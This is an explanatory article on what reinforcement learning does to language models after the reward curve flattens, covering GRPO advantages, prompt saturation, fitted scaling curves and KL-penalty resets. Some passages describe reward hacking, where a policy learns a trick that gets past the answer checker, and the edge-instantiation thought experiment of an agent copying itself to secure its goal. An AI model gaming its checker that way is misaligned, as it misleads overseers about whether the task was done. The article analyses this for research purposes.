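# What happens when reinforcement learning of language models continues after the reward curve flattens

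## What it means for a reinforcement learning run to plateau

Reinforcement learning is a late stage of language-model training. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Developers rely on it most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. The reward curve tracks the average score over a run. It usually climbs quickly, then slowly, then stays roughly level, and this level stretch is called a plateau. Some developers stop there, while others keep going, which raises the question of whether training still changes the model when the curve is flat, and in which direction.

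*Edge instantiation* (Yudkowsky, 2016) raises the worry that, in advanced AI, hard optimisation of a stated goal ends in an extreme solution that the people who set the goal did not intend. A plateau restrains this process if the optimisation pressure on the model stops when the score levels off, but if the pressure continues, a flat curve is no evidence that the process has ended.

### One training step

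The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it defines a probability distribution over responses. Each training step begins with a batch of prompts, and the policy writes several complete responses, called rollouts, to each one. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 48 mathematics problems per batch in most of its experiments, with 16 rollouts per problem, or 768 per step. A program then gives every rollout a score, called a verifiable reward. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs unit tests instead. The pass rate is the share of rollouts that are scored as correct.

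A raw reward of 1 carries little information by itself, since on an easy problem almost any response earns it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, therefore compares each rollout with the others on the same prompt. The survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, gives the group-relative advantage of rollout i as

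A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where r_i is the rollout's reward, μ is the mean reward of the group and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update then raises the probability of the tokens (the word fragments in which the model writes) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move any single token.

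Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. When a solution fails because of an error in its last line, the update lowers the probability of the correct lines too. Across many rollouts the correct lines should recover, because they also occur in solutions that succeed. Still, the algorithm reinforces whatever the successful rollouts have in common, whether or not it helped them succeed.

### When a prompt still gives a gradient

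If all 16 rollouts on a prompt are correct, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all 16 are wrong. In either case the prompt is saturated, meaning it contributes nothing to the reward part of the gradient, the vector of weight changes that the update follows. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that this zero is exact and that the advantages within any group sum to zero.

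A group of rollouts escapes saturation, and so gives a gradient, only if it is mixed, with both correct and incorrect answers. If each rollout is correct with probability p, independently of the rest, a group of 16 is mixed with probability 1 − p^16 − (1−p)^16. This is about 81% at a pass rate of 0.9, 15% at 0.99, and 1.6% at 0.999, where a prompt gives a gradient on roughly one visit in 63. Above a pass rate of roughly 0.96, most groups give no gradient. *DRIFT* (2026), which derives the general formula, counts a prompt as medium-difficulty if at least 80% of its groups are mixed. For groups of 16, that means a pass rate between about 0.1 and about 0.9.

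On the rare visit when one of the 16 rollouts fails, the mean reward is 0.9375 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the failure gets an advantage of −3.87 and each of the 15 successes gets +0.26. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the general rule that the size of a success's advantage is the square root of the number of wrong rollouts divided by the number of correct ones, and the size of a failure's advantage is the reciprocal.

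| Failures among 16 rollouts | Advantage of each failure | Advantage of each success | Sum of absolute advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.87 | +0.26 | 7.7 |
| 2 | −2.65 | +0.38 | 10.6 |
| 4 | −1.73 | +0.58 | 13.9 |
| 8 | −1.00 | +1.00 | 16.0 |

A nearly solved prompt rarely produces a training signal, but when a single rollout fails, that rollout receives a strong push. Using a simplified model that omits clipping and treats the rollouts as two clusters, *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that the gradient for the whole group grows with the total positive advantage and peaks when half the rollouts succeed. A group with one failure has about half of that maximum. Because failures are rare, the average is much lower still. At a pass rate of 0.99, the expected sum of absolute advantages per visit to the prompt is about 1.2, compared with 15.5 at a pass rate of 0.5.

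Much of the lopsidedness comes from dividing by the group's own standard deviation. Without that division, the failure would get −0.94 and each success +0.06, and the group's total would be 23% of the maximum instead of 48%. More generally, *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) says that the division spreads the learning signal, which would otherwise peak at medium difficulty, over the whole range of pass rates between 0 and 1.

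Khatri and colleagues instead divided every advantage by the standard deviation of all the advantages in the batch. This usually weakens the effect. If the answers to each of the other prompts split evenly between right and wrong, the divisor is close to 0.5 and the lone failure gets about −1.9. But if every group that still gives a gradient has exactly one failure, the divisor falls back to 0.242 and the failure gets −3.87 again. In their comparison, group normalisation, batch normalisation and no normalisation all led to similar pass rates, so the choice may affect ability less than one would expect from the arithmetic.

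A policy with a 0.999 pass rate on a 0-or-1 reward still has a little expected reward left to gain. A thought experiment in *edge instantiation* has similar arithmetic. An artificial agent has to fill a cauldron, and its goal is worth 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. The agent can raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron, and a maximiser of expected score prefers to do so. But the cauldron agent searches for plans, including extreme ones, whereas GRPO can only act on differences among rollouts that the policy happens to produce, so it will not find an elaborate safeguard against failure unless some rollout already contains one.

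### Saturation during a run

As a policy improves, more of its prompts saturate. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trains models to operate phone interfaces, plots every prompt by the mean and spread of its rewards. The prompts are widely scattered before training, but afterwards they cluster where the spread is almost zero, most densely near a mean reward of 1.

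The problem can also occur earlier in a run. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and report that 28% to 45% of training batches lost their gradient in this way. The paper refers to "batches", but its formula counts prompts within a batch. Its main training set consisted of problems of intermediate difficulty, which should limit saturation. Across 245 configurations, the early rate of collapse accounted for 62% of the variance in final accuracy. The loss and accuracy curves don't reveal the problem because both look stable while the updates shrink. A run can therefore plateau because the model has little left to learn, or because a large part of the data no longer produces a gradient.

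Saturation at the bottom can be just as severe. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) studies policies damaged by earlier training on fixed examples and reports that, at the worst point, 85% of groups had no gradient.

Training on saturated prompts can still measurably change a model. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected problems from the MATH dataset that the starting model solved in all eight attempts, then ran ordinary GRPO on them for two epochs. The average score over eight benchmarks rose from 28.15 to 28.93 for a model of 1.7 billion parameters, and from 35.76 to 38.74 for one of 4 billion. Some individual scores changed more. The 4-billion model's accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition problems rose from 13.1% to 27.4%, while its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell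 from 38.9% to 31.3%. GPQA-Diamond is small, so part of that fall may be noise.

A likely reason is that saturation is a property of a particular sample of rollouts, not of the prompt. A problem with a true pass rate of 0.9 passes an eight-out-of-eight filter 43% of the time, and its next eight rollouts have a 57% chance of including at least one failure. A set chosen this way contains many problems that are only close to solved, and those still give occasional gradients. The movement in Yang and colleagues' scores is therefore good evidence that training continues near full reward, but weaker evidence about what would happen at exactly full reward.

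Researchers have also tried to get a gradient from saturated groups, with mixed results. He et al. insert invented reward values when they compute the mean and standard deviation, so that the real rollouts get non-zero advantages, and they report gains of 4 to 6 percentage points over GRPO. Yang et al. tried a similar method, adding invented zeros to groups in which every rollout was correct. It helped the smaller model, but in the larger one all five variants did worse than plain GRPO. Asking the policy to write wrong solutions, and using those as the failures, worked better in both models. Real wrong solutions give the update something specific to move away from, whereas invented zeros raise the probability of all the successful rollouts equally, which only reinforces what the policy was already doing.

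### Four curves that can go flat

"The run has plateaued" can refer to at least four different curves, and they do not flatten together.

Training reward is the average score of the rollouts that the run learns from. Recording it takes no extra work, but it is easy to misread because many recipes change the set of prompts during training. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any problem once its pass rate reached 0.9. The average can then stay level while the policy improves, because it no longer includes the solved problems. Other recipes replace saturated prompts until every prompt in the batch has both correct and incorrect rollouts, so the average can never reach 1.

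The pass rate on held-out problems of the same kind avoids that trouble. Khatri and colleagues held out 1,000 random problems from their 53,000 and tested the policy on them every 100 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem. They fitted a sigmoid to this curve to predict the results of longer runs.

Benchmarks from other sources, such as competition problems, measure how well the skill transfers. In Khatri and colleagues' smaller-batch runs, benchmark scores stagnated early while the held-out pass rate kept rising. Training reward can also flatten before or after test scores do. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on one mathematics problem. Training accuracy levelled off near 100% before step 100, but the average test score rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. When they used 1,209 problems,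 test scores did not improve noticeably after step 1,000, although training accuracy had still not levelled off at step 2,000.

True reward is a separate measure of whether the policy did the intended task. The training score is only a proxy for it, and a policy can raise that score without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. An older Anthropic experiment, described in a survey by Wang and colleagues, shows how the two can diverge. The researchers split human preference judgements in half and trained a scoring model on each half. They then trained policies to score well on the first model and checked them with the second. The two scores agreed early on but diverged at high reward, where the first model's scores were too high. The second model was also a proxy, so the true gap could have been larger or smaller than the measured one. For a run with verifiable rewards, the equivalent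 check is a second set of tests that are never used in training.

True reward matters most for edge instantiation, but developers often have no curve for it. The true reward can be rising, level or falling while the proxy reward is flat.

### Plateaus at full reward and below it

The height of the plateau matters as much as the choice of curve. When training reward is flat near 1, almost all responses to almost every prompt succeed, and the remaining reward gradient comes from occasional failures. This gradient makes the model more reliable by pushing it away from the failed response and towards whatever the successful ones share. The weights can also move when no prompt gives a reward gradient, because a KL penalty pulls the policy back towards a frozen earlier copy of itself (the reference policy), an entropy bonus pushes it towards more varied output, and weight decay shrinks the weights.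 Numerical error can distort the remaining updates when the sampling software and the training software assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

A plateau below full reward is harder to interpret. Suppose a run's average reward has settled at 0.6. The policy might solve every prompt 60% of the time, in which case practically all groups of 16 are mixed, and every step produces large gradients that either cancel out or fail to add up to progress. Or it might always solve 60% of the prompts and never solve the rest, in which case every group is saturated and the reward gives no gradient. Both runs would have the same flat reward curve, but recording each prompt's pass rate is enough to tell them apart.

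Real runs fall somewhere between these extremes, and prompts that the policy rarely solves can still change it. The calculation for a lone failure also applies in reverse. If 15 rollouts fail and one succeeds, the success gets an advantage of +3.87, the largest possible in a group of 16, and each failure gets −0.26. If the successful rollout used a sound method that the policy seldom uses, the update makes the policy more likely to use it again, and the plateau may end. But if the rollout got past the checker by a trick, the update reinforces the trick just as strongly.

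## The 100,000 GPU-hour run and its fitted curve

When a reward curve levels off below full reward, its height alone cannot show whether the policy has nothing left to learn or just needs more compute. To find out, Khatri and colleagues trained long enough to see the curve bend and fitted a formula that could forecast where it would end. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour). The longest run used 100,000 of these to train a model of 8 billion parameters for 7,400 steps, following a recipe they named ScaleRL.

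### The design of the run

The model trained first on worked reasoning examples, then with reinforcement learning on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Each point on the curve comes from 16 attempts at each of 1,000 held-out problems, so random variation in sampling typically moves it by less than half a percentage point. Testing every 100 steps gives about 74 points over the whole run.

The standard setup used 80 GPUs, 64 to generate rollouts and 16 to update the weights. With 80 GPUs, 100,000 GPU-hours takes about 52 days. The longest run used 2,048 rollouts per step, compared with 768 in most of the other experiments. (The paper once calls these 2,048 prompts, but it compares the figure with the 768, so it probably means rollouts.) At 16 rollouts per problem, each step covered 128 problems, and the whole run made about 18 passes through the training set. Hard problems were repeated more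 than 18 times, because ScaleRL stops using a problem once the policy solves it 90% of the time.

The learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up, so a shrinking step size cannot explain why the curve flattened. The objective also had no KL penalty to limit how far the policy moved from the reference model.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues describe the held-out pass rate with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

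R_C = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent so far, R_C is the pass rate at that point and R_0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the asymptote, the pass rate that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of its total gain, A − R_0. B controls the steepness, so with a larger B the policy makes most of its gain within a narrower range of compute around C_mid.

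For the longest run, the fit gave A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours. At 50,000 GPU-hours, (10,909/50,000)^1.70 is about 0.075, so the policy has made 1/1.075, or 93%, of its total gain.

| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% |
| 10,909 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |
| 200,000 (beyond the run) | 99% |

The second 50,000 GPU-hours produce less than 5% of the total gain. That would be only about 3 percentage points even if the policy had started from a pass rate of zero. Near the ceiling, each doubling of compute closes a little over two-thirds of the remaining gap, so reaching 99% of the total gain would take about 163,000 GPU-hours and 99.9% about 634,000.

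Under this formula, the curve never becomes exactly flat, so the step at which the plateau starts depends on how small an improvement must be to be ignored.

### Testing the forecast

To test the formula, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the points between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, then let the run continue to 100,000. The later points fell close to the forecast. The researchers left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours because reward rises almost linearly during roughly the first pass through the data, and because less stable recipes sometimes temporarily plateau early on. The choice of range made little difference for this run. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours gave the same asymptote of 0.645, and fitting the entire run gave 0.655.

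They also trained Llama-4 Scout, a larger model that uses only part of its weights for each token, and used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to forecast its pass rate at 45,000. For the 8-billion-parameter model in its ordinary configuration, they used the first 8,000 GPU-hours to forecast the pass rate at 16,000. Both forecasts also held up.

These tests are less demanding than they sound because, according to the fitted curves, both of those runs had already made about 90% of their gain when the forecast began, and the longest run had made 93%. A forecaster who predicted no further change after 50,000 GPU-hours would have missed the final pass rate by about 3 points at most. The tests do rule out a collapse or a second climb in the pass rate during the second half of the run.

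The choice of formula matters more when the data come from earlier in a run. Researchers usually model the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, with a power law, which here takes the form R_C = A − D/C^B. When Khatri and colleagues fitted this formula to the same points between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, they got A = 1.0, which would mean the policy eventually solves every problem on every attempt. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the estimate to 0.74. Only a fit to late data, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, recovered the right value.

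The likely reason is the shape of the early curve. On a logarithmic compute axis, the slope of a power law is B·D/C^B, which falls from the start. The slope of this run rose until about 11,000 GPU-hours and then fell. A power law cannot reproduce that rise, so the best fit is a gentle, almost straight line whose ceiling lies far above the data. Well past C_mid the two curves agree, because the sigmoid approaches a power law with D = (A − R_0)·C_mid^B.

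The comparison wasn't perfectly even, because the search for the best sigmoid covered only asymptotes between 0.45 and 0.80, which excluded 1.0. But the fitted asymptote of 0.645 is well inside that range, so the limits probably did not produce it.

To see how much the asymptote varies by chance, Khatri and colleagues trained the ordinary configuration three times. The fitted asymptotes varied by at most ±0.015, and they adopted ±0.02 as the error margin for comparing recipes. Three runs is a small sample, and the margin may not hold for larger batches or models.

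### Different recipes, different ceilings

The fitted curves approach different values of A for different recipes, so A does not measure the most that an 8-billion-parameter model could learn from these problems.

| ScaleRL run | A | B | C_mid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 rollouts per step | 0.605 | 1.77 | 2,818 |
| 768 rollouts per step (ordinary configuration) | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| 2,048 rollouts per step | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
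| Responses of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Larger model (Scout) | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

At 16,000 GPU-hours, the run with 768 rollouts per step has made 97% of its gain and looks finished, while the run with 2,048 has made only 66%. The first run levels off at about 0.61, but the same model, with the same problems and the same reward, goes on to about 0.64 when each update averages over more rollouts. A developer who looked only at the first curve might mistake 0.61 for the model's limit. The difference between the two asymptotes is only slightly larger than the error margin.

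Allowing longer responses had a similar effect. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, early progress slowed and the asymptote rose from 0.610 to 0.645. Some of the increase may come from the test rather than the training, since a policy with more room to reason may solve more held-out problems even with the same weights. In *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn that a higher score can mean a higher ceiling, faster progress towards the same ceiling, or a change in what the score measures.

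Model size made the largest difference in the table. Scout outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute that model used. By contrast, the asymptote stayed between 0.585 and 0.610 when the number of rollouts per problem varied from 8 to 32 with the total per step held fixed.

The most surprising result is that reducing rounding error raised the fitted asymptote. Much of the training-inference mismatch, the small disagreement over token probabilities between the sampling and training software, arises in the model's last layer. In an early experiment, computing that layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs raised the asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61, with the same model, problems and reward. A developer who saw only the 0.52 run flatten would have had no reason to suspect that rounding was limiting it.

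The effect of the 32-bit layer depended on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues later started from the complete ScaleRL recipe and removed one component at a time, training each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. The 8-billion-parameter model reached about the same ceiling without the 32-bit layer, but the layer still helped Scout.

The choice of loss function also affected the asymptote less in the complete recipe than in the early experiments. In those experiments, the asymptote was much lower with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that ignores a token once its probability has moved too far, than with CISPO, which limits the weight of such a token but keeps learning from it. In the complete recipe, DAPO reached a similar asymptote but was less efficient, with B at 1.77 compared with 2.01 for CISPO. All the versions with one part removed ended within the ±0.02 margin. This may be because several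 of the components guard against the same instabilities, so any one of them can be removed if the others are in place.

In the baseline, saturated prompts counted in the batch average and diluted the signal from the other prompts. Excluding them from the average also raised the asymptote, as did permanently dropping problems with a pass rate of at least 0.9. Both changes direct more of each update to problems the policy still gets wrong, which suggests that part of an ordinary plateau comes from using rollouts on solved problems.

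The paper is not entirely consistent about which choices affect the asymptote. Its abstract lists problem selection among the choices that mainly affect efficiency, but the paper attributes a higher asymptote in its experiment to dropping solved problems. It also makes conflicting statements about the method for handling rollouts from slightly outdated policies. When differences in the asymptote are near the ±0.02 margin, it is hard to tell whether a choice raises the asymptote or speeds up progress toward it.

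The fitted curve and its ceiling describe the pass rate on held-out problems. These come from the same collection as the training problems, so a policy can improve on them by learning what is particular to that collection. In the smaller-batch runs, scores on outside benchmarks stagnated early while the held-out pass rate kept rising. This stagnation did not appear with larger batches, and scores on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept improving with compute. The policy's entropy followed nearly the same path at 768 and 2,048 rollouts per step, so the variety of its outputs does not explain the difference between batch sizes. A developer who cares about competition problems would need a separate forecast for them.

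### Runs that end before the bend

Few projects can afford to train until a sigmoid flattens. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, argue that a run cannot reliably identify its ceiling unless it is long enough to reach saturation, and that most of their own runs covered only the earlier part. They therefore replaced the sigmoid with a log-linear law:

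R(C) = R_ref + B_lin · log10(C/C_ref)

R_ref is the fitted pass rate at a chosen reference level of compute, C_ref. Every tenfold increase in compute adds B_lin to the fitted pass rate, with no ceiling.

On a logarithmic axis, the sigmoid is steepest at C_mid and nearly straight around it. In the 100,000 GPU-hour run, the slope stays within 16% of its maximum from about 6,600 to 18,000 GPU-hours. A run confined to that range would look log-linear, and its data would provide little evidence about whether the pass rate would level off at 0.645 or at 0.9.

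Shen and colleagues worked mostly with small models that play chess. They trained each model first on human games, then on examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves, and finally with reinforcement learning on puzzles, where the reward was 1 only if every move in the solution was correct. The training on human games strongly affected the results of reinforcement learning. Models that predicted human games better had higher pass rates after a given amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.93 to 0.99. Models that had seen more games also improved faster, with a correlation of 0.84 between B_lin and the logarithm of the number of training tokens.

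Only the runs of the 20-million-parameter model contained enough information to fit a sigmoid. In those runs, too, performance before reinforcement learning predicted the ceiling. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same general pattern across 14 checkpoints from a single long run. So the height of a plateau depends on the model's earlier training as well as on the reinforcement learning recipe. Shen and colleagues treat the log-linear law as a local trend because the slopes shrank for stronger models on easy puzzles that those models had almost solved.

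In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the two laws against each other. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, in two runs, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps, then extended training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. This test was harder than ScaleRL's in one respect, because they forecast scores on outside benchmarks, including programming and planning tasks, instead of on problems from the training collection.

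Over the first 200 steps, the sigmoid and log-linear laws were often almost indistinguishable. Both explained more than 99% of the variance in the average score, and between about 85% and 99% on individual benchmarks. They diverged only in the extension. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear forecast. The mixed run began to saturate, so the sigmoid followed it better on the mathematics and planning benchmarks, while the log-linear law increasingly overestimated its scores. Forecasts for mathematics and the average were reliable up to about twice the fitted compute. Forecasts for programming and planning were more erratic, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to noise in training.

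There is good reason to be cautious about the fitted asymptotes, the scores at which the curves level off. Fitting the same scores against training steps instead of GPU-hours sometimes gave a quite different asymptote.

| Training problems | Benchmark | A, compute in GPU-hours | A, compute in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH500 (mathematics) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mathematics | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
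| Mathematics | ACPBench (planning) | 0.693 | 0.723 |
| Mathematics and code | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 0.466 | 0.458 |
| Mathematics and code | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.485 | 0.380 |
| Mathematics and code | ACPBench (planning) | 0.762 | 0.740 |

An asymptote of 1.000 is just the highest value the fit allowed. On LiveCodeBench, the policy trained on mathematics scored only 35.3% at step 200, up from 29.4% before training, but the fit gave it a ceiling of 100% and put the halfway point at about 20,000 steps, 100 times as many as the data covered. For the mixed run on the same benchmark, changing the unit of compute moved the ceiling by more than 10 percentage points. Cheng and colleagues conclude that such values describe the shape of the curve within the fitted range and do not establish a long-run limit.

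ScaleRL's estimate of 0.645 for its recipe's ceiling is more reliable, because the run continued far beyond C_mid and got most of the way to that ceiling, and the estimate barely moved when the fitting range changed. An asymptote calculated from a run that is still climbing steadily is less reliable.

### Deriving the flattening

A curve can fit well without explaining why the policy stops improving. Two papers from 2026 try to derive the curve's shape from the training process.

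Cheng and colleagues use a simplified policy that first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose there is one training prompt and the policy already carries out every valid strategy as well as it ever will. Then only u, the probability that it chooses a valid strategy, can still change. In their model, u grows at a rate proportional to u²(1 − u)².

One factor of u(1 − u) appears because the reward gives a direction only when some attempts succeed and others fail. The other appears because a probability close to 0 or 1 barely responds to a small change in the scores that produce it. Growth is therefore slow when valid strategies are rare, fastest when u is one half, and slow again as u nears 1. The policy's improvement levels off because, as it succeeds more often, it has fewer failures to compare with its successes. The same effect saturates a prompt under GRPO.

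Cheng and colleagues prove that both fitted laws approximate the exact solution of this model over a limited range, with an error that shrinks as the square of the range's width. The main text gives error bounds below 1% when u changes by up to 30 percentage points, but an appendix gives bounds of 4.90% for the sigmoid and 1.75% for the log-linear law when u goes from 65% to 95%. The approximation can therefore be noticeably worse close to saturation. Cheng and colleagues also point out that the fitted A need not equal the reward the policy finally reaches.

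The proofs require strong assumptions, including that training on the one prompt helps on every problem in the benchmark. The proofs make it less surprising that such simple curves fit real runs, but a developer can't use them to determine how far a particular curve can be extended.

Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, reduce the policy to a single number, its expected reward p, and study how p approaches a stable value p*. With e = p − p* as the remaining distance, they derive

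m·e″ + c·e′ + k·e = noise

where e′ is the rate of change of e and e″ is the rate at which that rate changes. The same equation describes a weight on a spring in a thick fluid. The stiffness k pulls the reward towards p*, the damping c slows it down, and the inertia m comes from the optimiser's momentum and from rollouts that an older copy of the policy wrote. When the learning rate is small, damping dominates and the reward follows

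R(t) = R_∞ − (R_∞ − R_0)·e^(−λt), with λ = k/c

where R_∞ is the plateau, t is training time, and the e on the right is the base of natural logarithms. The pull weakens in proportion to the distance left, so progress slows as the reward nears the plateau. A version that keeps the inertia also reproduces the slow start that many runs show.

Ghosh and colleagues fitted that second version to training runs on grade-school mathematics, with three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and either 4 or 16 rollouts per prompt. It explained at least 91% of the variance in training reward. Changing the number of rollouts left the plateau and the general shape of the curve almost unchanged, as the fitted equation predicts, and mainly affected the noise. With 4 rollouts per prompt, the fits to held-out reward explained only about 55% to 69% of the variance, and in two of the three models held-out reward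 lagged behind training reward. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the poor fits to sparse measurements, taken every 100 steps.

This model explains how reward approaches a plateau better than why the plateau exists, because it assumes, following earlier work, that there is a stable value p* below full reward. The stiffness is also proportional to the strength of the KL penalty. ScaleRL has no KL penalty, so the derivation doesn't apply directly to the 100,000 GPU-hour run.

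The exponential curve also makes a different prediction about very long training. If a policy has made 93% of its total gain, the exponential predicts that doubling the training time will bring it to 99.5%, whereas ScaleRL's sigmoid predicts 98%. For the 100,000 GPU-hour run, the difference is about 1 percentage point in the pass rate, which is within the error margin, so the run cannot show which prediction is correct.

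### What the pass rate leaves out

All of these laws describe an average of right and wrong answers, so a held-out pass rate of 0.645 does not show how the successes are spread over the problems. Khatri and colleagues sampled each problem often enough to measure that spread, but the fitted curve uses only the average.

The policy continued to receive a reward gradient while the curve was flat, because the loss included only prompts with both correct and incorrect rollouts. Roughly half of the 7,400 steps fell in the second 50,000 GPU-hours, at the same learning rate as before. Together, those updates raised the pass rate by at most 3 points. They may largely have cancelled out, or they may have changed the policy without affecting the pass rate. Khatri and colleagues also tracked benchmark scores, entropy and cut-off responses, but the fitted law covers none of them.

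The other two groups did examine their policies, at an earlier stage of training, and found considerable change. Shen and colleagues measured the probability of each legal move in their chess puzzles during the first 750 steps. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the policy already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. It also often raised the probability of a wrong move that the policy already favoured, while the correct move stayed outside the top three and the score remained zero.

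Cheng and colleagues tested their policies on tasks outside mathematics. After 200 steps of training on mathematics alone, the Qwen policy's score on MATH500 had risen from 75.5% to 87.4%. Its score on following instructions fell from 66.2% to 59.6%, and its score on using software tools fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, although reading comprehension improved greatly. In one tool task, the original model made the single call that the prompt asked for. The trained policy made the same call, but failed because it then simulated further interaction and repeated the call. The example shows that a policy can pick up new habits that its mathematics score doesn't measure, but it doesn't show what happens on a plateau, because mathematics scores were still rising at this point.

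Testing on held-out problems doesn't solve this, because an answer checker still grades only the final answer. If a policy learned a trick that got past the checker on the training problems, the trick would probably work on the held-out problems too and raise the asymptote of the fitted curve.

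## A small model trained through repeated plateaus

Khatri and colleagues kept one recipe fixed as its curve flattened. NVIDIA's technical report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) instead describes eight consecutive runs on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Whenever the model's scores fell or stopped improving, the researchers ended the run, changed something and continued from a recent copy of the policy. The eight runs took about 16,000 GPU-hours in total, or three weeks on 32 GPUs.

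### Eight runs

The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already learned long step-by-step reasoning by imitating a much larger model. NVIDIA trained it on about 136,000 prompts in five domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Mathematics and science answers received a reward of 0 or 1, and each program received a reward equal to the fraction of tests it passed.

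In most of the runs, the policy generated 16 rollouts per prompt within a window of about 8,000 tokens. The recipe was a variant of GRPO with a small KL penalty. It skipped saturated prompts, which makes the average training reward a poor guide to progress, so the plateaus described here are plateaus in validation scores. The researchers relied mainly on these scores to decide when to intervene, but also watched response length, entropy and the distance from the reference policy. The validation set covered AIME 2024, Codeforces programming problems, GPQA-Diamond, the instruction-following test IFEval and a graph-colouring puzzle.

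| Run | Change at the start | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training begins on every domain except instruction-following | Validation scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | Reset of the reference policy and optimiser, with the same data and settings | Scores rose again while response length stayed fairly stable |
| 3 | Instruction-following data added | Responses suddenly grew longer, because the policy repeated its answers and failed to stop |
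| 4 and 5 | Penalty for responses that do not end properly | Responses became slightly shorter, and gains began to level off |
| 6 and 7 | 32 rollouts per prompt, with two resets | Scores rose again and responses lengthened |
| 8 | Window of 16,000 tokens, back to 16 rollouts | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones in other domains |

Only runs 4 and 5 ended in a plain plateau. Run 1 ended in a decline, and its Codeforces score dropped sharply when the researchers continued it. Run 3 ended because of an undesirable behaviour that the original reward did not penalise.

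*Scaling Up RL* also mentions cases in which validation scores levelled off while the KL divergence from the reference policy suddenly jumped. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, so these cases are fairly direct evidence that a policy can change quickly while its benchmark scores stay flat. However, a jump in KL divergence does not show how the answers changed.

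Other developers also change the training when the reward plateaus. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a run of about 5,000 steps on science and mathematics questions. When the reward stopped improving, the developers merged several earlier copies of the policy into a weighted average to stabilize training. They also gave the policy harder questions once its accuracy reward had stayed above 0.7 for about 20 steps, and gradually raised the number of rollouts per question from 8 to 16. Because of such changes, long runs like these cannot show what would have happened if the original recipe had been kept.

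### Why a KL penalty can cause a plateau

With a KL penalty, the policy maximises

expected reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single prompt, a standard result gives the best possible policy as

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where π_ref(y) is the reference policy's probability of response y and r(y) is the reward. If the reward is 0 or 1, the odds of a correct answer can therefore rise to e^(1/β) times their value under the reference policy, and no further.

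Suppose β is 0.5 and the reference policy answers correctly 20% of the time, so its odds of success are 0.25. The best policy multiplies those odds by e², or 7.39, which gives odds of 1.85 and a pass rate of 65%. The pass rate then stays at 65% because raising it further would increase the penalty by more than the reward. If the developer makes the current policy the reference, the penalty drops to zero and the best policy's pass rate rises to 93%. Another reset raises it to 99%.

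NVIDIA explains its own resets similarly. As training goes on, the KL term can dominate the loss, and the updates shrink. The researchers therefore periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the current policy and cleared the optimiser's memory of past gradients.

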